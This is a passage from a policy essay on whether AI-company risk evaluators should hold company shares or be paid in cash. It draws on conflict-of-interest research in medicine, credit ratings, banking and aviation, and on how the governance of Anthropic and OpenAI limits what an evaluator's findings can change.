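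The gene-therapy rule separates people by task, and so would the proposal to pay only risk evaluators in cash. A scientist who invented a treatment could keep her shares as long as someone else decided which patients were fit to receive it.

Researchers have studied the effects of money more in medicine than in any other field. A 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence, pooled comparisons of studies sponsored by drug and device makers with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on whether a product worked and 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. Ordinary flaws in method did not explain the difference, and the sponsored studies were better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who had received which treatment. Companies may choose products that are likely to succeed, or compare them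 with weak alternatives. The review measured the effect of company sponsorship and did not isolate the effect of scientists' own financial stakes.

In a 2017 *BMJ* study of 190 drug trials, Rosa Ahn and colleagues found that trials were more likely to have positive results if their lead researchers had financial ties to the drug's maker, even after accounting for who funded the trial. But those ties included consulting fees, speaking fees, travel and employment, and only about a tenth of the researchers reported owning stock.

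Drug advisory committees are a closer parallel to an evaluator's job. The FDA asks outside experts to review the evidence on a drug, which is often mixed, and vote on questions such as whether to approve it. *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior* (Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues, 2017) explains that the FDA first checks the experts' disclosures for conflicts under section 208 and for ties that might merely look like conflicts.

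*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) is the largest study of these votes. It covered 1,379 committee members and, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund (2016), almost 16,000 votes at about 380 meetings over 15 years. Members whose only financial ties were to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote in its favour. The effect was largest for members who sat on that company's advisory board and no competitor's, whose odds of voting for the company were about five times those of members without ties. If a member without ties had an even chance of voting for a drug, five times the odds would mean a chance of about 83%.

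Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias. Their odds of voting for the company were 16% higher than those of members with no ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps their interests partly cancelled out, since approving one company's drug could hurt another that also paid them. Or perhaps several companies had hired them because they were leading experts, who would have voted on the merits anyway. An AI evaluator paid in shares is more like the members with a single tie, because most of her stake is in the company she assesses.

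Still, Pham-Kanter could not assign financial ties at random. Companies probably fill their advisory boards with experts who already think well of their products. If so, some of those experts would have voted for the drug without being paid. The study is also limited evidence about shares in particular, since its strongest result concerns a working relationship with the company.

Other studies of the same committees reached different conclusions. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* used the FDA's own narrow definition of a conflict and found that members with conflicts had a consistent but weak tendency to vote for approval. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. The study also found that members' level of expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than money did. *Conflicts of Interest in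 United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review of research up to November 2024, also found mixed evidence about members' votes.

The review found a much clearer pattern among members of the public who spoke at the meetings, where those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Again, money may have influenced who attended more than what they thought. A company might pay travel costs for patients its drug had helped, and those patients would praise the drug sincerely.

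Strict rules can also exclude the people who know most. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, an earlier version of the study that tried both definitions, found that the average expertise of these committees' members dropped sharply after Congress tightened their conflict rules in 2007. The FDA lost this expertise because it had to leave conflicted experts out. An AI company could keep an evaluator on the job by replacing her future shares with cash of equal value, so it should lose less expertise.

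### Credit ratings and bank risk staff

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until about 1970, the big American agencies earned their money by selling ratings to investors. Moody's then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. In 2012 John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used the gap between these dates to study how who pays affects ratings, comparing Standard & Poor's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds.

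When investors paid Standard & Poor's, it gave lower ratings than Moody's did. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds where the agency had more reason to please the issuer, because it could expect larger fees or because the issuer's credit was weaker. This is better evidence of cause and effect than most of the medical research offers, since the researchers could compare the same agency before and after the change, and also compare it with a competitor.

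In a 2011 study mentioned by Duflo and colleagues, John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams that judged complex bundles of debt at the same rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and later downgrades were more likely where the two teams disagreed more. Keeping assessors away from customers may therefore help even within a single company.

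Since 2007 the SEC has also prohibited a credit rating agency from rating a company if an analyst who works on the rating directly owns the company's securities. As with auditors, the company being assessed can still pay for the assessment.

Banks employ risk and compliance staff, who can object to a loan or trade that would earn the bank money. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, called for banks to pay these staff independently of the business areas they oversee. For example, the person who checks mortgage lending should not get a bigger bonus when the bank sells more mortgages. The Federal Reserve guidance that supporters of cash pay can cite is based on the same idea.

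Bank staff who oversee risk and compliance may still receive shares in the bank, and in the European Union some of them must. EU law requires banks to pay at least half of any bonus in shares or similar instruments to staff who materially affect the bank's risks, including the heads of risk and compliance, unless the bonus is small. Regulators hoped that people would be more careful if they would still own shares when a bad loan failed years later. European guidelines also recommend that staff in control functions receive most of their pay as a fixed salary, so that less of it depends on the bank's results.

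The bank rules therefore give only partial support to paying AI evaluators in cash. They distinguish between one business area and the whole company, which works well in a large bank, where rejecting a single mortgage product will barely move the share price, but less well at a company whose whole value depends on a few AI models. An evaluator at Anthropic who owns its shares has a stake in the business she oversees. Shares in a diversified parent such as Alphabet come closer to meeting the bank rules' standard.

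There is some evidence that independent risk staff are useful. In 2013 Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli reported that American banks with stronger risk management before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less extreme losses during it. One of their measures of strength was how much the chief risk officer was paid compared with the chief executive. But well-run banks may respect their risk officers more and also lend more carefully for other reasons. The study also doesn't show whether paying these officers entirely in cash would have made their work better or worse.

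### Engineers and drug-safety staff who own their employer's shares

Engineers at car makers, chemical companies and aircraft manufacturers make decisions on which lives depend, and many own their employer's stock, often through a retirement plan. Few people think this disqualifies them from making those decisions. People who ask why AI safety should be different can point to this example.

The Federal Aviation Administration does not have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some employees of manufacturers such as Boeing to certify on its behalf that designs and parts meet its rules. The manufacturer pays these employees, and they do not have to sell any shares they own in it. Commercial flying became extremely safe under arrangements of this kind, which is evidence that some people can judge safety honestly while owning shares in the company.

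The system has also failed badly. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A US House committee later criticised the arrangement and cited Boeing's 2016 survey of the employees who acted for the FAA. Of those surveyed, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

Congress responded in 2020 by making it unlawful for managers to interfere with these employees' work and requiring the FAA to approve each of them. It did not bar them from owning Boeing shares. Lawmakers apparently saw pressure from managers as the more urgent problem, which fits Thomas's view that equity matters less than other influences at work. But nobody compared representatives who held a lot of stock with those who held little, so the effect of the shares is unknown.

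Drug companies employ doctors and scientists to watch for side effects after a medicine goes on sale, and commonly pay some of them partly in shares. The law leaves these people less discretion than AI evaluators have. In the United States, a company must tell the FDA within 15 days of learning about a serious and unexpected side effect, even if it doubts that the drug was the cause. The staff still have to judge what counts as unexpected, and whether a cluster of cases means anything. But doctors and patients can also report the same events directly to the FDA.

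### Which comparison fits an AI evaluator?

The employees whom these professions allow to own shares usually work under an outside authority that can reject their conclusions.

| Person who judges the risk | Who pays them | May they own shares in the company they judge? | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear regulator's safety staff | Government | No | Courts and Congress |
| Outside auditor | The audited company | No | Audit regulators |
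| Bank risk officer | The bank | Yes, and some must in the EU | Bank supervisors |
| Engineer certifying for the FAA | The manufacturer | Yes | The FAA |
| AI company's risk evaluator | The AI company | Yes | Mostly voluntary outside testing and review |

Formally, an AI evaluator is most like a bank risk officer or an aircraft engineer. She is an employee, her colleagues know how she is paid, and nobody mistakes her for a neutral outsider. If only these similarities mattered, there would be little reason to forbid her to own shares. Anthropic's rule on financial interests likewise covers external reviewers but not the company's own staff.

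But her findings may matter more than theirs. The FAA must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, while an American AI company can generally release a model without a regulator's approval. If she wrongly judges a model safe and the company's leaders accept her finding, there may be nobody else who can stop the release. In that respect her work is closer to that of the NRC's staff, who aren't allowed to own any shares in a reactor company.

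Two other differences make the comparison with engineers less reassuring. Aircraft engineers have decades of accident reports and tests that directly measure whether a part will break, while AI evaluators often have to guess from proxies. Few engineers or bank risk officers probably have as much money at stake as many Anthropic employees do, and their professions came to accept employee shareholding with much smaller sums in mind.

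An AI evaluator has an insider's job with some of a regulator's responsibility. The case for treating her like an insider would be stronger if governments began checking AI companies' findings before release.

None of this research isolates the effect of owning shares. The Gujarat study, the bond ratings research and the Cochrane review all concern who pays for a judgement, and the Gujarat study also changed who chose the auditors and who checked them. The FDA studies and the *BMJ* study mix shares with fees, jobs and other ties. On this evidence alone, the first concern would be that AI companies hire, pay and can dismiss the people who assess their models, which would still be true if those people were paid in cash.

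The research on payment still has some bearing on equity. A Gujarat auditor who reported too much pollution risked losing a client, and a rating agency that was too harsh risked losing fees. Unlike the auditor, an AI evaluator who holds shares could lose money even if nobody at the company wanted to punish her, because a report that delays a model could lower the value of those shares. The flat fee in Gujarat broke the link between what auditors reported and what they earned. Paying an AI evaluator in cash would partly do the same, because a delay would no longer directly reduce the value of her pay. But the Gujarat auditors were also assigned at random and subject to surprise checks, and Duflo and colleagues expected some of their changes to work poorly without the others.

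## Whether a stake makes a safety warning more or less credible

An evaluator's shares may tempt her to play down a danger, but they may also make people believe her when she reports one. If so, a company that replaces her shares with cash might get more warnings from her and take each one less seriously.

### The costly-signal argument

A commenter on Scholl's 2024 post said the strongest objection to cash pay they had come across was that owning stock makes an evaluator's warnings more credible. If she owns as much stock as her colleagues, they know that a warning will cost her money, so they can assume she means it. Economists call this a costly signal, an action that convinces people because someone who didn't mean it would be unwilling to take the loss. An evaluator on a fixed salary takes no such loss, and colleagues may suspect her of being overcautious.

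The objection is also about loyalty. Colleagues will tend to see evaluators as part of the same group if they are ordinary employees, but may come to see them as a rival "AI safety" camp if the company pays them differently. The evaluators may come to see themselves that way too. An engineer who has spent a year on a model will probably accept a delay more readily if the evaluator who recommends it also loses money.

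A reply in the thread called this backwards. An evaluator should estimate the risk as objectively as she can, and the company should then do what it decided in advance to do at that level of risk. If the company's response depends on how loyal she seems or how much the warning cost her, its way of managing risk is broken.

The first commenter agreed with all of this but did not expect real companies to live up to it. They also thought it would be hard to choose the right actions in advance, even at a well-run company. The current frameworks support these doubts, because executives at both Anthropic and OpenAI decide what to do with a finding, so evaluators still have to persuade them.

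The commenter, who still favoured cash, thought a key question was how much of the problem lies with evaluators who fail to give warnings and how much with companies that disregard them. Shares could help if executives ignore good warnings, but not if an evaluator has persuaded herself not to give one.

Risking a financial loss also makes a warning more credible only if the speaker cares about the money. It adds little credibility for someone like Thomas, who expects to give most of his equity away, although the commenter noted that not caring about money might itself earn some trust. Owning shares therefore adds the most credibility to warnings from the people whose judgement the shares are most likely to distort.

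### Warnings and all-clears

If an evaluator is reluctant to warn, her warnings are more credible and her all-clears are less credible. Suppose that 5% of the models a company tests are dangerous. An evaluator who holds shares warns about 30% of the dangerous models and 1% of the safe ones. An evaluator paid in cash warns about 60% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

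The shareholder is 30 times as likely to warn about a dangerous model as about a safe one, while the evaluator paid in cash is six times as likely. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model is dangerous after each kind of finding. The last two rows of the table show what would happen with 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous.

| | Evaluator with shares | Evaluator on cash |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger after a warning | 61% | 24% |
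| Chance of danger after an all-clear | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Dangerous models passed, out of 50 | 35 | 20 |
| Warnings about safe models, out of 950 | 9 or 10 | 95 |

The company's choice of evaluator should depend on how its leaders respond to warnings. If they halt any model with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous, they will act on every warning from either evaluator. The evaluator paid in cash then stops 15 more dangerous models and about 85 more safe ones than the other does. These extra halts do more good than harm if releasing a dangerous model is more than about six times as harmful as halting a safe one. The 5% limit was based on a ratio of 19, so the extra halts are worthwhile under that assumption.

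But suppose the leaders halt a model only when they think it is more likely dangerous than safe. They would then act on the shareholder's warnings, which are right 61% of the time, and ignore those from the evaluator paid in cash, which are right 24% of the time. The shareholder would stop 15 dangerous models and her colleague none. So the costly-signal argument is strongest at companies whose leaders set a high bar for halting a model, and those companies are already failing to follow a sensible safety rule.

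The example assumes that owning shares only makes the shareholder more reluctant to warn. If it also made her worse at telling dangerous models from safe ones, her warnings would lose some of their extra credibility. The example also assumes that her audience knows about her stake and thinks a warning would reduce its value. Colleagues usually know both things, but the public may not know about the stake or may not think a warning would hurt the shares.

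### Why outsiders may suspect a sales pitch

Many people outside the industry think talk of catastrophe is good for AI companies. Saying that an AI system could endanger humanity implies that it is very powerful, which might attract investors and customers. And if fear leads to strict rules, large companies can afford to comply more easily than small competitors.

No poll seems to measure how many people suspect AI warnings of having an ulterior motive, but people who give such warnings keep having to respond to that suspicion. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), an engineer at Google, complained that some people see an ulterior motive in any call for AI regulation, usually hype or a wish for rules that favour the incumbents. He thought this reaction came partly from fear, because it would be disturbing if the warnings were sincere. The *FAQ* of PauseAI, a group that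 campaigns for a pause in AI development, includes the question of whether companies promote the idea of extinction to manipulate the public.

On this view, a speaker's shares make a warning less believable. Suppose an outsider thinks shareholders would warn of doom in 60% of cases where the danger is real and 50% of cases where it isn't (these rates are also invented). A shareholder's warning should then raise her estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 5% to only about 6%.

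The suspicion that safety warnings are promotional fits some warnings much better than others. Saying that AI in general might become uncontrollable could make a company sound impressive without delaying any of its products. A finding that a particular model must not go on sale next month usually costs the company money. Even then, outsiders have some reason for doubt, because Anthropic's shares rose sharply on the day it announced a delay in November, whatever the reason for the rise.

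When an evaluator recommends a halt, the first to hear it are executives and colleagues, who can tell whether it would cost her money. Her shares are therefore more likely to make the warning credible to them than to newspaper readers.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left in spring 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as its models approached human-level ability. He refused to sign the agreement it gave departing staff and believed this had cost him his equity. He guessed that the shares made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

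The company's terms became public that May. According to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), which carries the opening of a Vox report, employees who did not sign the agreement fairly quickly risked losing equity that had already vested. Some had to choose between potentially millions of dollars and the freedom to criticise the company. Those who signed also could not disclose the agreement's existence, so they could not explain their silence.

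Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the provision and that he hadn't known about it. Gizmodo then reported that leaked documents cast doubt on his claim not to have known, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. By July OpenAI had told current and former staff that it would not cancel vested equity, whatever they had signed. So Kokotajlo may not have lost the money in the end, but he expected to lose it when he refused.

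His refusal is a very clear costly signal, since he could have kept the money by promising not to criticise OpenAI. But he said at the time that he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say and wanted to stay free to criticise the company later. He also remained bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined. His sacrifice was good evidence that he was sincere and distrusted the company, but it was not evidence of how dangerous a particular model was.

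The agreements also made other people's silence harder to interpret. Suppose ten researchers leave a company with serious worries, and nine promise not to criticise it so that they can keep their shares. The public hears one critic and may conclude that the other nine were satisfied. A participant in a discussion of Kokotajlo's decision argued that anyone who signs a secret promise not to criticise a company should probably not hold a job in which people might take their silence as approval. A risk evaluator has such a job, because people will treat the absence of a warning from her as an all-clear.

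Even if equity doesn't bias an evaluator's judgment, it could keep her quiet after she leaves, because the company still has some control over her shares. It can't easily threaten to take back salary she has already been paid, but it may be able to make private shares less useful without cancelling them, by excluding her from the few occasions when she could sell. When US senators asked OpenAI to give up any power to exclude people from sales, it repeated its promise not to cancel vested equity but did not answer the question about sales.

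### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic before his shares vested, had spent four months there after about three years working on pretraining at OpenAI. He announced his departure on 8 September 2026 in a post accusing both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. Axios reported that the post had more than 115 million views within days. In it he insisted that the fears of people in the industry were not a marketing stunt, so he evidently expected readers to suspect that they were.

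Coxon owned no Anthropic shares, which gave him a good answer to people who think that warnings are hype, because he wouldn't profit if the company looked powerful. But under the costly-signal argument, a warning is more credible when the speaker still has something to lose by giving it. Coxon lost his unvested Anthropic shares by leaving, and he would have lost them even if he had said nothing. The loss shows how much he wanted to leave, but his later criticism of Anthropic didn't put any more of its shares at risk.

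Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. If governments had responded to his post by slowing the company down, those shares would probably have lost value, so under the costly-signal argument, owning them should have made his criticism of OpenAI more convincing. At a Stanford University event on 9 November, though, the political scientist Rob Reich asked whether the shares undermined Coxon's credibility. Coxon called them "blood money" and agreed that giving them up might make his case easier to argue, but said he liked money, NDTV reported. He added that he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything.

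People ridiculed him on social media, and a few days later he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He hasn't disclosed how many he owns. Investors reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion that month, so even a modest holding could be worth a lot.

Coxon's reason for keeping the shares had some merit, because selling them to someone else would not have made AI any safer. But a shareholder who warns of disaster still gets richer if nobody listens, and many people seem to find that hard to forgive. Donating the money should help persuade them, though perhaps not those who already suspect safety organisations of exaggerating the danger.

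His case is an imperfect guide to how people would treat an evaluator, because he had trained models and his warning was about the direction of the whole industry. Nobody could check it against test results, so people focused more on his motives than they might have if he had published evidence about one model. He also told the Stanford audience that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, and that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research.

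### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 a day later. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Saachi Jain, who later explained why OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Carlsmith also signed, as did Coxon, then still at Anthropic.

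Most of the people who signed the letter presumably hold equity, so it shows that owning shares doesn't stop people from publicly supporting measures that could slow their industry down. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a large loss. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the letter did not call on any company to slow down at that time. A slowdown across the whole industry should also cost each company's shareholders less than if their company stopped alone.

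Several signatories said they wanted a slowdown only if others joined in. "We can't do this unless everyone does," wrote Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic, in one of the 70 comments collected by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. This position is reasonable, since a company that stops alone may hand its lead to a less careful one. It is also the position a shareholder would find most comfortable, and readers can't tell from the letter which reason mattered more.

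The organisers worded the statement so that many people could accept it. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised them for asking for "pacing" and thought "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, called the statement progress but said it still played down the danger. A milder statement attracts more signatures, but readers learn less from each signature about what the signer would give up.

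Signing may not have been very risky either, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI, which both endorsed the letter. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, or nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. Some may have feared trouble at work, and others may just have wanted to avoid attention.

According to a count quoted by thezvi, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. If a large stake in a single company were the main thing keeping people quiet, the order should be reversed, because Google's shares depend least on AI models. But Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, and its chief executive signed, so these differences could easily hide an effect of equity.

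In November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a very different letter, threatening to leave unless he returned. His dismissal had put a planned sale of employee shares in doubt. A much larger proportion of staff signed this letter, which might have protected their equity, than signed the one that might eventually reduce its value. The comparison is suggestive at best, because many signatories admired Altman or feared that the company would collapse without him.

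The 2026 signatories may still be sincere. O'Callahan believed that everyone he knew who had signed meant it. But people who rationalise also believe what they say, and an evaluator who supports a coordinated slowdown in principle may still find reasons to pass the model she is assessing.

### Would disclosure help?

If a stake changes how credible a warning or an all-clear is, evaluators could disclose what they own. A reader who knew that a Risk Report's author held $20 million in shares could trust her all-clear less and her warning more.

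Experiments suggest that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance, and advisers who had examined it more closely sent them suggestions. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about this incentive and about $24 when they did.

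The guessers allowed for some of the bias after learning about it, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less than guessers who had been told nothing, while their advisers earned more. Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect guessers to discount their advice, and that they may feel freer to give biased advice once the other person has been warned.

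Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in 2013 that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the information came from a third party or when people could decide in private. A company might therefore do better to have someone else tell reviewers about an evaluator's holdings than to make her announce them in a meeting.

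Other studies are more encouraging. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found in 2013 that disclosing a conflict of interest neither hurt nor helped. In 2019 Sah found that disclosure could make advice less biased where professional norms required advisers to put the client first, perhaps because it reminded them of their duty. An evaluator who takes pride in protecting the public might respond similarly.

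The experiments differ from an evaluator's work in two important ways. The advisers with the coin jars knew that they were exaggerating, whereas an evaluator who rationalises has no reason to think she needs to compensate for anything. The guessers also wanted the right answer, while executives who own shares themselves may be happy to accept an all-clear from another shareholder. Even a careful reader would not know how far to discount the all-clear, because nobody has measured how much equity changes evaluators' findings.

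Disclosure seems most useful when people can respond by getting rid of the conflict of interest. In a 2014 study, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. An evaluator at Anthropic has much less choice, because the company refuses to negotiate pay and its shares are subject to a lock-up.

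## Whether evaluators' pay matters if executives keep their shares

Executives decide whether to act on evaluators' advice, and they usually own far more shares than evaluators do. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Dario Amodei, counting options, stock units and some shares that he only votes on other people's behalf. At the listing price they were worth about $20.4 billion, a thousand times the holding of the evaluator with $20 million. If a halt cut the share price by 30%, their value would fall by about $6.1 billion. Amodei has pledged 80% of his wealth to charity, so his own loss might be about $1.2 billion. This raises the question of what a company gains by paying its evaluators in cash if the person who reads their reports has this much at stake.

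The answer depends on how often executives act on warnings. In the invented example from the discussion of credibility, an evaluator with shares warned about 30% of dangerous models and one paid in cash warned about 60%. If executives halt a model after 80% of warnings, the company stops 24% of dangerous models with the first evaluator and 48% with the second. If they halt after only 10% of warnings, it stops 3% and 6%. Paying the evaluator in cash doubles the number of dangerous models stopped in both cases, but in the second case the company still fails to stop 94% of them.

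The objection is therefore a good argument for dealing with executives' shares too, but a weaker one for ignoring evaluators' shares. An executive who had sold all her shares would still depend on evaluators' reports, and she couldn't act on a warning that an evaluator had persuaded herself not to write.

### When an unbiased report changes the outcome

A report has the most influence when the company has decided in advance how it will respond to a given finding. If the rule is to stop when a model passes a certain test and adequate safeguards aren't in place, executives who want to go ahead must openly break the rule or rewrite it.

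Without such a rule, a report can still help if it reaches someone who has the power to intervene and less to lose, such as a board committee, a trustee or a regulator. California passed a law in 2025, SB 53, that requires the largest AI developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. It also protects employees who assess such risks if they report serious dangers. But the summaries would be of little use to the state if evaluators had talked themselves into concluding that a model was safe.

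An evaluator's report also creates a record, so if a model later causes a disaster, courts and investigators can ask who read the warning and what they did about it. An executive who overrules a clear warning takes a personal risk that she would not face if the report had said there was no strong evidence of danger. Investors in a listed company may also sue if its public statements about safety contradict what the company knew.

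Paying evaluators in cash instead of equity doesn't help much if only people who want the model released see the report and no rule requires them to stop the release. It also doesn't prevent executives from influencing the report before anyone writes it, by setting the deadline, choosing the questions or deciding how many evaluators to hire.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to have a rule under which safety findings could halt training. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models by how dangerous they were and set the safeguards each level needed. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that, according to the policy, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards. Employees reportedly told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast,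 like Ulysses sailing past the sirens.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

The change made an evaluator's finding less likely to lead to a halt. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had reached a dangerous level without the right safeguards was supposed to be enough for a halt. Now executives must also consider whether the benefits justify the risk and how far ahead the company is. Suppose such a finding would once have raised the chance of a halt from 20% to 90%, and now raises it only to 30%. If a halt would cut the share price by 30%, the expected loss from reporting the finding drops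 from $4.2 million to $600,000 for the evaluator with $20 million in shares.

The new policy probably reduces the pressure on evaluators, but mostly because less depends on their findings. More depends on the judgment of people with much larger stakes, and whether Anthropic has a significant lead is a vague enough question to invite rationalisation. An executive can justify continuing by emphasising a competitor's latest release, or stopping by emphasising the competitor's weaknesses.

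The old rule also had problems. When a finding automatically halts a release, everyone who wants the release has a reason to pressure the person who makes the finding. The company could also rewrite the rule, and it eventually did.

Anthropic can still stop on its own if its leaders choose to, and in November it postponed pretraining its next model. But according to thezvi, who read the whole prospectus, the company presents slowing frontier AI development as something the industry must do together. The policy no longer requires a long halt, so an evaluator who recommends one has to persuade the leaders.

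### Who can overrule Anthropic's leaders?

Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of shares, which separate votes from money to an unusual degree.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, staff and founders | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | None |
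| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes certain directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters only | None |
| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |

Anthropic's founders had no extra voting power before the company prepared to list, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Each founder now has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so Amodei can't control it alone. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. But the seven founders own almost equal numbers of shares, so a halt would cost each of them about the same.

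Under this arrangement, shareholders can't vote the founders out for delaying a model, even if the share price collapses. That removes one source of pressure on the founders' decisions, but their own wealth is still at risk.

Selling shares doesn't reduce the founders' votes, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. But a founder who sells too many can lose their place in Founder LLC, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports. Investors usually want such a rule because it stops someone from controlling a company in which they no longer have a stake. It also discourages the people with the largest conflicts of interest from selling.

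#### The trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's main answer to this problem. According to Anthropic, the trustees own no equity in the company, take no share of its profits and are paid only for their time and service. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that ordinary companies make directors answer to shareholders and often pay them in shares. It wanted a majority of its own directors to answer to people without a financial interest in the company as well as to shareholders.

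In a dispute with the founders, the trustees can be sure of only three of the seven board seats, although WVXU reported that they appoint four directors. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the trust elects three directors by itself and shareholders elect three others, with the founders holding most of the shareholder votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee.

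NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to replace directors and hope that the new board acted. That is a slow way to stop a release, especially since the trust usually learns of decisions on Risk Reports only after they are made. In the one case that needs the trust's approval beforehand, an unbiased report would reach the trustees, who own no shares, while they can still refuse.

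Founders and shareholders can also abolish the trust. WVXU reported that this would take the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. The unanimity requirement is a real protection, because a single founder can block the move. An older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, criticized the company for not publishing enough about how stockholders could overrule the trustees. The prospectus supplies some of that information.

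Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita worries that if a dispute arose over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and neutralise the trust's powers. Even the prospect of such an alliance might deter trustees from starting a dispute they expected to lose.

On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If so, some risk evaluators could help decide the trust's future, and those who had refused equity would have little or no say. Employees who pledge the most may care more than others about safety, but a long halt would cost their charities the most.

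Whether staff would side with the trustees depends partly on who works at Anthropic. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Only five people made this criticism, and a company spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to its vision.

#### Amodei's pledge

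On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he added. The six-week postponement he announced 11 days later is consistent with that promise, but a delay that short is only a mild test of it.

Nobody outside the company can enforce the pledge. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. That makes it harder for shareholders to sue over a costly delay. But Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that he knew of no way for the public to sue if the board neglected that purpose. He called the legal form "a flexibility, not a mandate", and it does little to make reluctant executives stop.

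### OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Three of them, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outside directors without equity in the company. The fourth, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist and had a financial interest in it. All four sat on the board of a nonprofit that controlled the business and had no duty to increase profits for investors.

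The dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return, and almost all the staff signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered to match their pay. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the decision and signed the letter too. Altman came back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

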